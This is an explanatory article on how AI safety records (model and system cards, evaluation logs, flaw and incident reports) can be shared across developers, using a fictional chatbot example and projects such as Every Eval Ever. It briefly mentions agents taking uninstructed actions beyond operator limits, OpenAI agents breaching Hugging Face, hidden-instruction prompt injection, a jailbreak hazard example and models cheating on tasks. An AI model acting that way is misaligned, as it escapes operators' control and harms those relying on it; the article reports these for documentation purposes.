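# Interoperability of AI safety records across developers

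## What interoperability means for AI safety records

A safety record is any structured statement about the safety of an AI system, such as a table of test results or a report that a chatbot leaked someone's data. AI developers write these records, as do outside testers, researchers and public agencies. Interoperability is the ability of one organisation to use another's record correctly, without asking its author what it means or rebuilding it by hand. Each developer, testing tool and regulator tends to have its own layout and vocabulary, so a record that works well inside one company can be close to useless in another.

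### The records and their readers

The best-known record is probably the model card, a document describing a model's uses, tests and risks. A system card does the same for a model together with the product around it. Developers write both mainly for customers, regulators and the public.

Much of a card's content comes from evaluation results, which are a model's scores on a set of test questions. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes produce these scores, usually with an evaluation harness, which is software that puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and saves the results. Anyone choosing between two models needs these scores, as does an evaluator who wants to avoid paying to run the same test again.

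Flaw reports often come from outside researchers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. A trick that gets round one chatbot's safeguards may well work on others, so the developer's competitors need the report too. An incident report describes a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. Both developers and outsiders file incident reports, and regulators and public incident databases collect them.

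Two more kinds of record, provenance metadata and refusal categories, look less like reports. Provenance metadata is data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and with what tool. The AI tool usually writes it, and websites that later show the file must be able to read it. A watermark does a similar job with a signal hidden in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. Refusal categories are lists of harmful requests that a model should turn down. Some developers enforce them with a guard model, a classifier that checks requests or answers against the list. A business that builds on two companies' models needs to know whether "dangerous advice" covers the same requests in both.

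### Four conditions for a useful record

Suppose a fictitious developer, Northlake, tests its chatbot, Heron, on 200 requests for help with fraud and reports a result of 4%. A bank considering Heron can interpret that result only if four conditions hold.

1. Somebody recorded the information. If nobody at Northlake noted whether Heron's safety filter was on during the test, no format will bring that fact back.
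2. Software can read it. If the 4% exists only as a bar in a chart in a long PDF, a person at the bank can copy it out, and then do it again for the next model and the next version. This is the usual state of things for cards: most are PDFs or web pages, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), and very few have a structure that software can take in.
3. The terms mean the same to the reader as to the author. Northlake means that Heron helped with 8 of the 200 requests. The bank's other supplier reports the share of requests its model refused, so there the same performance would appear as 96%. And if one company counts a vague, half-useful answer as a refusal and the other counts it as help, the two figures differ for a reason that neither of them shows.
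4. The record reaches that reader. Northlake may keep the result in an internal database, or send it to a regulator that has to hold it in confidence.

A failure of the third condition is the worst kind because nobody notices it. A bank that can't get or open a record at least knows that it has nothing, while a bank that misreads the 4% figure has a wrong answer and no reason to doubt it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect evaluation results in one layout, gives the real example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.

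Whether a record meets the four conditions depends on who is reading it, and sometimes the fourth should not be met. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department for an international network of government evaluators, distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer whose model is being tested. The developer may need every detail of a successful attack, but the public version should leave out whatever would help someone repeat it. The post also recommends withholding some test questions, since published ones tend to end up in the training data of later models. A record can therefore be fully interoperable between Northlake and a regulator even if the bank never sees it.

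Older fields divide interoperability in much the same way. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, written for public services, has legal, organisational, semantic and technical layers. The semantic layer aims to ensure that "what is sent is what is understood", and within it the Commission separates the exact format of the data from its meaning, which are the second and third conditions above. The legal and organisational layers mostly concern delivery. The framework contains much less about facts that nobody wrote down. The US Congress included delivery in its definition of interoperability for health software. Under the *Interoperability* section of the 21st Century Cures Act, a system must exchange and use records "without special effort on the part of the user", must allow complete access for authorised uses, and must not engage in "information blocking". A hospital system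 that withholds files therefore does not meet the definition, even if its file format is perfect.

### Schemas, taxonomies, crosswalks and converters

A schema is a written specification of a record's fields, the type of value each one takes, and which ones are required. A schema for Heron's test might have a whole number for the count of requests, "on", "off" or "unknown" for the filter, and a field for whether a low score is good. Batzner and colleagues' schema has that last field and another for whether the developer, an independent party or the record's contributor ran the test. Their records are machine-readable, meaning software can extract each field without interpreting prose. A validation program checks each new record for missing fields and wrong types, but it does not check whether the values are true, so a false score in the right field will pass.

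Deciding how much information to require is difficult. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model's documentation should cover. Batzner and colleagues instead required very little, because a strict schema would exclude existing results whose settings were never recorded. Their collection therefore has gaps, but these are visible because each record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in default values.

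A taxonomy is a fixed list of categories with definitions, such as kinds of harm. A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories or fields of one scheme to those of another. Some rows are easy to fill in because the two schemes use different words for the same thing. For example, Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and explain that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second.

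The row for "incident" is harder. Longpre and colleagues count any real-world event that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, whatever the cause. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a narrower term, "control incident", from guidance that US agencies published in October 2026. A control incident requires an AI agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker directs, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count as the primary cause. So if an attacker tricks an agent into leaking customer data, that is an incident for Longpre and colleagues but not, on its own, a control incident under the guidance. A crosswalk can mark the two terms as overlapping, but it can't make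 them equivalent, and adding up totals from two databases as if they were gives a meaningless number.

A converter is software that rewrites records from one format into another, often using a built-in crosswalk. It can move a value to a new field, rename a category or turn Northlake's 4% into 96%, provided the definitions match. It can't fill in the missing filter setting, because nobody recorded it.

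### The arithmetic of translation

The usual argument for a common format is that it reduces the number of converters needed. If there are n formats and everyone wants to read everyone else's records, each format needs a one-way converter into each of the other n − 1, or n(n − 1) converters in all. With a common format, each needs only one converter into it and one out of it, or 2n in all.

| Formats | Direct converters, n(n − 1) | Through a common format, 2n |
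|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 132 | 24 |

The first three rows are the worked example in Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work on connecting business software. A common format requires more converters than direct conversion when there are fewer than three formats, but beyond three it requires fewer, and the difference grows quickly. Adding a thirteenth format would require 24 new converters with direct conversion and two with a common format.

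The figure of 132 converters for direct exchange assumes that every party exchanges records with every other, but safety records often don't move that way. If 12 developers all report to a single regulator, they need only 12 converters into the regulator's own format, and adding a separate common format would raise the number to 13. With two regulators, a common format reduces the number from 24 to 14, a much smaller saving than from 132 to 24. A common format can also need fewer than 2n converters. A shared archive that only takes records in needs one converter per format, and Batzner and colleagues' converters work this way.

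Some converters are harder to write than others. One that renames fields takes an afternoon, while one that has to reconcile two meanings of "refusal" may be impossible, even if only a few converters are needed. A common format moves some of that difficulty to the start, because people have to agree on what its fields mean before anyone can convert anything. *Application Integration Hub*, a slide by Berners-Lee that makes the same argument for business software, lists a "higher level of initial understanding" alongside the benefit of needing fewer converters. Information that the common format has no field for tends to get lost in conversion, or ends up in a catch-all field that software can copy but not interpret.

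### Format, test, policy and disclosure

People who argue about common formats are often arguing about something else. Four different things could be common to Northlake and its competitors:

- With a common format, each company states its score, the number of requests and the filter setting in the same fields. They may all have run different tests.
- With a common test, each company uses the same 200 requests and the same rules for scoring the answers.
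- With a common safety policy, they agree on what to do about the score, for instance never to release a model that helps with more than 2% of the requests.
- With a duty to disclose, each has to hand the result to somebody, in whatever form.

Standards bodies, which publish technical specifications, already separate the first two. *Types of standards*, from Croatia's standards institute (HZN), has separate entries for a "testing standard", which covers test methods, and a "standard on data to be provided", which lists the characteristics that a supplier or purchaser must state. A common format for safety records is the second kind.

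Each of the four can exist without the others. *Every Eval Ever* is a format without a common test. It stores two quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark as valid records, and the data show that the testing software differed. Disclosure without a format is common in policy. The Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that documentation was a regular feature but that most frameworks gave little detail on what the documents should contain or what form they should take.

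A shared record format doesn't create a duty to report incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that after OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the case fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, says people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably and so design mechanisms that suit none of them. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. A single schema might serve both, but the rules on who must send what, and when, would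 still differ.

Much of the disagreement looks milder once a common format, a common test and a duty to disclose are treated separately. ISED warns in its post that overly rigid approaches to evaluation reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. That worry is serious for a common test, but weaker for a format that lets each evaluator describe a different test. Similarly, someone who hopes a common format will reveal hidden failures actually wants a duty to disclose.

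A shared format isn't entirely separate from policy, though. A required field puts some pressure on a company to disclose what belongs in it. Taxonomies also reflect policy choices. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements about acceptable AI behaviour, and that others may dispute theirs. A developer can therefore reasonably suspect that adopting a format will bring obligations.

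### The claim that interoperability is neglected

Several groups argue that the field neglects interoperability, though most discuss only one kind of record and few use the word. Longpre and colleagues describe flaw reporting for AI as "decades behind" flaw reporting for ordinary software. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that every party needs but no single party has enough incentive to build. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) reported that no broadly adopted community framework existed for sharing AI failures confidentially. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that earlier efforts to fix evaluation reporting remain only proposals.

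The complaint extends to rules as well as records. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier comparisons of AI policies and standards found similarities and differences but did not look at ways to bring the policies and standards together. It uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean consistency between countries' rules, which is broader than usable records. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, an opinion piece by Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), adds that no official crosswalk links the risk classes of different jurisdictions.

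Nearly all of these authors were also proposing a remedy, which gives them some reason to describe the gap as wide, though they know it better than most people do. Their projects are also evidence that the gap is getting attention. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the US guidance that Hoefer describes sets up channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with three federal agencies.

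Whether the problem is "neglected" depends partly on what the word means. If it means that hardly anyone is working on the problem, a count of funded projects and official programmes would test the claim, and a high count would be evidence against it. If it means that the effort is small compared with the loss, the count settles little, because ten rival schemas with no users would raise the count without reducing the loss. Better evidence would be the share of developers that publish records in a format somebody else defined, and how often a second organisation uses those records.

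Whether shared formats are neglected depends partly on why records can't be used outside the company that made them. If the main reason is that nobody recorded the facts, or that the company withheld them, then low spending on formats would be about right, and any neglect would be in record-keeping and disclosure. If most of the facts are recorded and public, but presented in charts and company-specific terms, the case that formats are neglected looks much stronger.

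## Model cards and system cards

The first model cards were one or two pages long. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them because developers had no standard way to describe how well a machine-learning model worked, or for whom. For example, commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only after the systems were in use.

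The model card template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as the groups of people involved), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Most suggest details to report, such as the version number, which lets a reader match a known bug to the right model. One stated aim was to let buyers compare candidate models. But Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to tailor the sections to the model and the audience, and did not expect them to reveal proprietary training methods. The template therefore does not fix section names and contents as a schema does.

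As companies built chatbots and other products around their models, some began to publish system cards too. *Blueprints of Trust* credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole product, not only in the model. The name now covers different kinds of documents. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, among other things, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's describe safety tests at length. Microsoft publishes similar material in its Transparency Notes, and Google mostly publishes model cards.

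*AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documents for five leading models of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 document described the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk, hacking and deception. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document covered the model's behaviour as an agent, its attempts to cheat on tasks and its welfare. xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. Meta's Llama 4 document emphasised environmental footprint, fine-tuning and safeguards. Google's Gemini 3 document had detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety.

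### Comparing two cards on one question

Suppose a bank wants to know whether GPT-5 or Grok 4.1 is easier to jailbreak. The evidence may be in a system card, a technical report, a code repository or a blog post. The most likely places are the parts of xAI's document on refusals and adversarial robustness, and the parts of OpenAI's on outside attacks and system-level protections. The bank then has to work out whether each figure describes the model alone or the model with its product's filters, which can stop attacks that would otherwise work. It also has to check which version was tested, because companies often update a model without updating its documentation. Even then, the two figures may come from very different tests.

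*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that would save readers much of this work, and fills it in for three models using what their developers had reported. Two of these summaries, both for small open models, offer little safety information to compare. The safety section for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct gives a score of 80.6 on the Tülu 3 Safety test but lists the metric as "N.A." For Qwen3-4B-Base, every cell in the safety section is "N.A."

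The developer of the model on that second card may have seen no point in safety tests, because a base model has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot. Or the developer may have run some tests and not published the results. A reader can't tell which from "N.A."

### Different names and missing contents

*AI Transparency Atlas* measured both how hard information is to find and how much of it is missing. It examined the five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. It counted 947 distinct section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and the licence under 8.

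The last four figures depend on which names the study treated as meaning the same thing. It used fuzzy matching, which groups names that are similar but not identical, but it doesn't specify the algorithm or how similar two names had to be. One common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other and divides by the length of the longer name. "Intended use" becomes "Intended uses" with one change in 13 characters, so the two are 92% similar. "Training data" and "Training date" are also 92% similar, despite their different meanings. "Getting started" and "Intended use" are spelled very differently, though both could reasonably go under usage.

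The study describes its groups as semantic, so it may have compared meanings instead of spellings, which can also produce errors. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software matches passages of text to the fields of a card, using 276 decisions on which the human annotators all agreed. Two models that score similarity each had the right top choice less than 14% of the time, while the best generative language model reached 63.5%. Matching short headings is probably easier than matching passages, but 97 is still best read as an estimate. Some of the 97 names may also mark real differences. For example, "Intended use" normally introduces what a model is for, and "How to use" the code for running it.

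Differences in naming are a nuisance but fairly easy to fix. A crosswalk with 97 rows would map every usage label to one field. A language model, which the *Atlas*'s own extraction software uses, can often find the right passage without a crosswalk. Neither method can supply information that the developer left out.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, more than 90% of the Hugging Face model cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 65% mentioned safety evaluation anywhere in the card, many of them only superficially. Bias and fairness appeared in 60%, and interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its answers internally, in about 20%. The paper's text puts several safety topics below half, but by its own figures only interpretability is that low.

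A section may be missing because it doesn't apply to the model or because the information is in another document. The sample included many types of model, and one that sorts photographs of leaves may not need a jailbreak test. The *Atlas* partly accounted for information published elsewhere by scoring 50 models on everything its software could find in public, including reports and blog posts. Deception, hallucinations and child safety are each worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The models lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety. Unless the software missed a great deal, most of the information on these topics is not public.

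Developers have some reason to write better cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 Hugging Face cards, found that cards moderately affect how often people download a model. The incentive is to document whatever helps users choose a model, which may or may not include its safety results.

### Machine-readable formats

Hugging Face model cards already have a simple structure. Each card is a text file with an optional block of labelled metadata at the top, which lets software search by fields such as licence, language and training datasets. Developers put most of what they write about safety in the free text below.

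Two more formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, come from software security. They are used for software bills of materials, which are inventories of a program's components that a company can consult when someone finds a fault in one of them. Both formats now cover AI models. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its G7 partners on what an AI inventory should contain.

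The AI profile in SPDX can record a model's architecture, training data, performance metrics and dependencies. The conformance rules on SPDX's *AI* page require exactly one licence finding for each AI package, which reflects the format's origins. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate of version 3.1 for testing, with a new profile named Safety. Readers of system cards could easily misunderstand that name, since the profile has no obvious place for a jailbreak rate. Bennet (2026) writes in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the profile helps manufacturers automate compliance with safety standards for cars, avionics, medical devices and industrial control.

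CycloneDX comes closer to a model card. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026 for version 1.7, describes fields for test scores, intended users, technical limitations, fairness and ethical considerations. The designers based these fields largely on a now-archived Google toolkit and plan significant improvements. CycloneDX reports that Ecma International, a standards body, ratified version 1.6 in June 2024. The project scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026. CycloneDX also reports that more than 300 tools use the format for software inventories, but the figure doesn't show how many handle model cards. Snyk, a security company, has announced that one of its products handles them. Its customers want to know which models are running in their own software, which is a different task from comparing two developers' safety tests.

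The research proposals leave more room for information about risk. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format for documenting one use of a system instead of a model. Its example is a tool that monitors students during online exams. A visual card with nine sections gives people a summary, and a linked graph of facts lets software check, for instance, whether the provider has any measure against discrimination. In a survey of 23 students, the design scored 66.3 out of 100 for usability, slightly below the 68 that usually counts as average. The students leaned towards agreeing that users would need technical help. It was still unclear how widely the format would be adopted.

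*Blueprints of Trust*, by a group at Red Hat, goes furthest on safety. Its Hazard-Aware System Card logs known hazards, with the probability of each and the safeguard against it, and lists the hazards fixed in the current version. Each hazard gets an identifier. In an invented example, ASH-2025-0142 identifies a way to get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. A customer's software could then block the installation of any system whose card lists a hazard without a safeguard. Until a central body exists, each company would issue its own identifiers, and the group admits that these could overlap and cause confusion. The format exists as a schema with sample data and proof-of-concept code.

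### The EU Model Documentation Form

Only one of these formats, the *Model Documentation Form*, has the backing of a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes the form for the documents that the Act requires. The form combines tick boxes, numbers and short descriptions with recommended lengths, such as 20 words on architecture and 400 on the training process.

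The form also specifies whether the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model may see each item, but it has no column for the public. For example, the AI Office can request a model's exact size, while the other two groups get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters. Developers must offer the companies their information without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

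*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

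The form has no field for the results of safety tests, though. Developers use it to describe how they looked for unsuitable or biased training data, but not to report how often the finished model helps with fraud. The separate safety chapter deals with severe risks and applies only to the few most advanced models. The Commission also distributes the form as a Word document. Software could extract the tick boxes and numbers with some effort, but the longest answers would still be prose.

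### One result as prose and as fields

Northlake's chatbot, Heron, can serve to show what happens when a safety result moves from prose into fields. Suppose Northlake's system card contains this passage:

> Heron helped with 8 of 200 fraud requests (4%) with its safety filter on. In six of the eight cases the tester claimed to be a fraud investigator. We have retrained the filter to catch this, but have not repeated the test. Our testers had two days and worked only in English, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

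The table puts the same information into the model card fields of CycloneDX 1.7.

| Prose | Nearest field | What the field loses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 200, or 4% | Performance metric, with type "fraud help rate" and value "4" | The two counts, unless Northlake writes them into the type, and the fact that a low score is good |
| Filter on | A custom property | Its meaning to other companies' software |
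| Six testers posed as investigators | The name of an ethical consideration | The link to the 4% |
| Filter retrained but not retested | The mitigation strategy for that consideration | Any way for software to tell a tested fix from an untested one |
| Two days, English only, so 4% is probably too low | A technical limitation | The "so", since nothing connects this entry to the score |

The fields improve on Northlake's prose in one way, by including a confidence interval. For 8 out of 200 (4%), the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the bank shouldn't conclude much from the difference between that rate and a rival's 5%.

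Real entries lose information in similar ways. OWASP CycloneDX's guide includes an example entry on jailbreaking for Alibaba's Qwen-7B. The entry warns in one sentence that users may get round the model's safety training and recommends adding a guard model, but it gives no success rate. The guide says that no agreed standard exists for ethical considerations, and recommends putting any further description in the name field. Software can copy such an entry but can't compare it with another company's.

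Filled-in fields can also contain errors. In another example, the guide gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Someone apparently centred the interval on the 95% confidence level instead of the score. With about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. A rule that the score must lie inside its interval would have caught the error.

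### Prose beside a structured core

Adding more fields wouldn't recover everything in the table. A developer's case for releasing a model is usually an argument: the score is low, the testers were skilled, the filter will stay on, and so the remaining risk is acceptable. If one step fails, the conclusion may fail too, but a field containing "risk: low" shows none of the steps. Golpayegani and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they had to condense many items in the AI Act's documentation requirements that were too detailed for a summary card. Fields can also encourage developers to write just to fill them. *AI Transparency Atlas* acknowledges that developers might write their documents to raise its score.

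The main proposals avoid this problem because they don't replace system cards with forms. The *Atlas* recommends publishing its small core set of fields alongside the usual PDF or web page. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends generating the readable and machine-readable versions from the same data, which should keep them consistent. That works well for scores and version numbers, but somebody still has to write the argument.

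For Heron, a sensible core would contain the 8, the 200, the model version, the filter setting, "retested: no", and a link to the passage above. The bank's software could then collect the figures for 20 models, and a person could read the few passages that might change the decision. But busy readers might stop at the core and repeat the 4% without its warning, so the core should have a field next to each score for the test's known limits.

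## Evaluation results and the software that records them

Several programs help produce the scores in a model card, and each can change the result. Northlake's 4% depends on Heron and also on the harness, the service that ran the model, the settings and the scoring rule. The bank needs to know all of these to judge whether it can compare the figure with another supplier's.

### From prompt to published score

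Batzner and colleagues traced one odd result in detail. HELM, an evaluation harness from Stanford University, had recorded scores of zero for Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, on a test of reasoning from facts and rules in plain English. The zeros came about as follows:

1. HELM turned each test question into a full prompt.
2. It sent the prompts to a copy of the model. Nobody had specified which copy, so HELM used one at Together AI, a company that runs models for other people.
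3. The model answered under HELM's settings. These were a temperature of zero, which keeps randomness to a minimum, a limit of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and an instruction to stop at the first line break.
4. HELM scored the answers. They all began with a line break, so cutting them off there left nothing, and an empty answer scores 0.
5. HELM saved the prompts, settings and scores in its log files, which its maintainers published.

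When Batzner and colleagues ran the same test on their own machines, the answers weren't empty, and the scores were low but above zero. The hosting service and the stopping rule therefore contributed to the published zeros as much as the model did. In a safety test, an empty answer to a fraud request would probably count as a refusal, so the same fault could make a model look perfectly safe.

Scores can also differ without any error. On a multiple-choice question, lm-eval-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, can treat the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. HELM often checks whether the model's written text exactly matches the right answer. If the right answer is B, a model that gives B the highest probability but writes "I think it's B" could pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

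### What three harnesses save

HELM, lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI all save machine-readable logs, but a program written for one harness's logs can't read another's.

| | HELM | lm-eval-harness | Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Four, plus an optional fifth with the averages | A results file, plus files of individual answers if the user asks for them | One log |
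| Route to the model | A named deployment, which may be blank | A model type and one string of arguments | A model path, such as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" |
| Time of the test | A time for each request | One date for the run | The start time |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation and number of questions | Standard error | Standard error, sometimes with the standard deviation |

The last row could easily mislead a reader. For Heron's 8 out of 200, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.4. Anyone who confused the two would misjudge the result's precision by a factor of 14. Converting between them is simple if the record includes the number of questions.

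Information about how the model was accessed is harder to convert. If the deployment field in a HELM record is blank, the converter has to guess it from other fields. For lm-eval-harness, it splits the argument string and infers the service from the model type.

Inspect AI's log is the most detailed of the three for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). It can include each tool call, the limits on the run and the settings of the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the test runs. If a second model graded the answers, the log may also include that model's name and instructions. This is useful for safety tests because a grader with stricter instructions will mark more answers as harmful.

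Log formats also keep changing. Release notes from UK AISI (2026) list two new versions of Inspect AI on 25 October. A later version fixed a bug that could make a truncated log read as empty instead of causing an error. Someone has to maintain each converter as the harness changes.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

*Every Eval Ever* started in February 2026, and by June its schema had reached version 0.2.2. Each record covers one run of one model and has up to five blocks:

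- Source metadata gives the organisation that supplied the result and the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. It also separates results that someone copied from a paper or leaderboard from those that came directly from a test run.
- Model information gives the model's name and developer, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- Generation configuration holds the temperature, the token limit and similar settings.
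- Evaluation results have one entry per score, with the dataset, the metric and the score's direction. An entry can also give the range of possible scores and the uncertainty.
- Instance-level data is an optional second file with every prompt, answer and score.

A separate field holds the harness's name and version. Anything that doesn't fit goes under "additional details".

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema's design, and about 110 more commented informally. The schema included a field only if an existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could probably supply it. It therefore mostly covers what people can already report and may omit information that a reader would want.

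The project maintains converters for the three harnesses, and volunteers have written others for at least 15 leaderboards and benchmarks. Contributors can validate a record on their own computers before a bot checks the submission. The bot warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. Nobody edits a record after it is accepted. A correction is a new record with a link to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason, so that earlier analyses still work.

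A valid record needs a model, a harness, a dataset, a metric, a score and its own creation date. It doesn't need the temperature or even the date of the test, and the harness can be "unknown".

The rule against filling gaps with default values has at least one exception. If an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter records a score of 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. A reader can't tell from those two fields whether the score was missing or the answer was wrong.

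### What the collection contains and lacks

By May 2026 the collection had about 230,000 results from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues counted 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the model count includes some models more than once because their names are spelled differently. Their list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each, and two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The schema has a naming convention but no fixed list of names.

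The paper also reports how often each field has a value, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of questions behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |
| Model licence | 3% |

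These averages give every format the same weight, however many results it supplies. If one format supplied 98 results without the platform and another supplied two results with it, the average over formats would be 50%, although only 2% of the results name the platform. In the real collection, the platform is missing or marked unknown in more than 98% of results.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* mixes two kinds of average. It reports that model providers identified the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The 2% is a share of results, but the temperature figure is an average over formats, so the share of results with a temperature could be much lower. Providers also aren't responsible for all the missing details, because about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research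 papers, and many of those papers test other organisations' models.

Converting a result to the common layout removes differences in format, so most of the remaining gaps are facts that nobody recorded or published, although software may also have failed to extract a setting from a paper's appendix. For platform and temperature, at least, missing information seems to be a bigger problem than incompatible formats.

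The main argument for sharing even incomplete results is that it saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimated that repeating all the runs would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mostly on the price of the model. They assumed 1,000 short questions per test and left out the cost of agents, which can be far higher. But reusing a score saves money only if the new user can tell what it measured, and many of these records don't contain enough information to show this.

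### One loss and two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower scores are better. Researchers often use it to check how much compressing a model has damaged it. Batzner and colleagues give two scores for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79.

Both start from the model's total loss, L. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. One program divides L by the number of tokens, T, and the other by the number of words, W:

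perplexity per token = e^(L/T)

perplexity per word = e^(L/W)

Taking logarithms gives L = T × ln(5.47) and L = W × ln(8.79). If L is the same in both:

T/W = ln(8.79) / ln(5.47) = 2.174 / 1.699 ≈ 1.28

The text has about 1.28 tokens per word (T/W). Raising a per-token score to the power of T/W converts it to a per-word score, so 5.47 per token becomes about 8.8 per word.

The mistake can reverse a conclusion. A compressed version of the model that scored 6.0 per token would look much better than the original if compared with 8.79, but it would actually be slightly worse, since the correct figure for the original is 5.47.

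In the paper's other example, OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. The two examples' ratios can differ because models split text in different ways, but 1.05 is surprisingly low for encyclopedia text full of names and rare words. Batzner and colleagues state that the total loss is identical in both scores, but the programs may have calculated it slightly differently, for example by giving the model passages of different lengths. Readers would need T, W and L to check this.

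*Every Eval Ever* stores the two measures under different names, which prevents anyone from averaging them by accident. It could convert one into the other only if the records also included token and word counts.

### Rerunning HELM's tests

Batzner and colleagues found the Pythia zeros when they reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the results with HELM's records, question by question. They first converted both sets of results to the common schema, then matched questions using a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and the correct answer. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

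The three failures were all on one benchmark, in which a model must decide whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no questions in common. HELM picks its questions at random from a table, and an update to pandas, a widely used data library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed picked different products. Anyone who paired the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

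On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. Some disagreement was inevitable because the temperature was 1.0, so a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right on any one run, two runs will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 4%, that comes to 92%. The real comparison was less straightforward because HELM's published log contains only one attempt per question, although its settings specified five. Its "best of five" score is also identical to its single-attempt score. The rerun saved all five attempts.

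Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. The hosting software is a plausible cause, but Batzner and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from those of numerical precision or the exact copy of the model used. Even for the zero scores, the common record showed only that the answers were empty. Finding out why required HELM's own lower-level files and its code history.

### Different tests under one name

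A shared schema can remove a discrepancy between two records if they contain the same facts in different forms, such as a standard deviation in one and a standard error in the other. If the tests themselves were different, the schema can at best reveal the difference.

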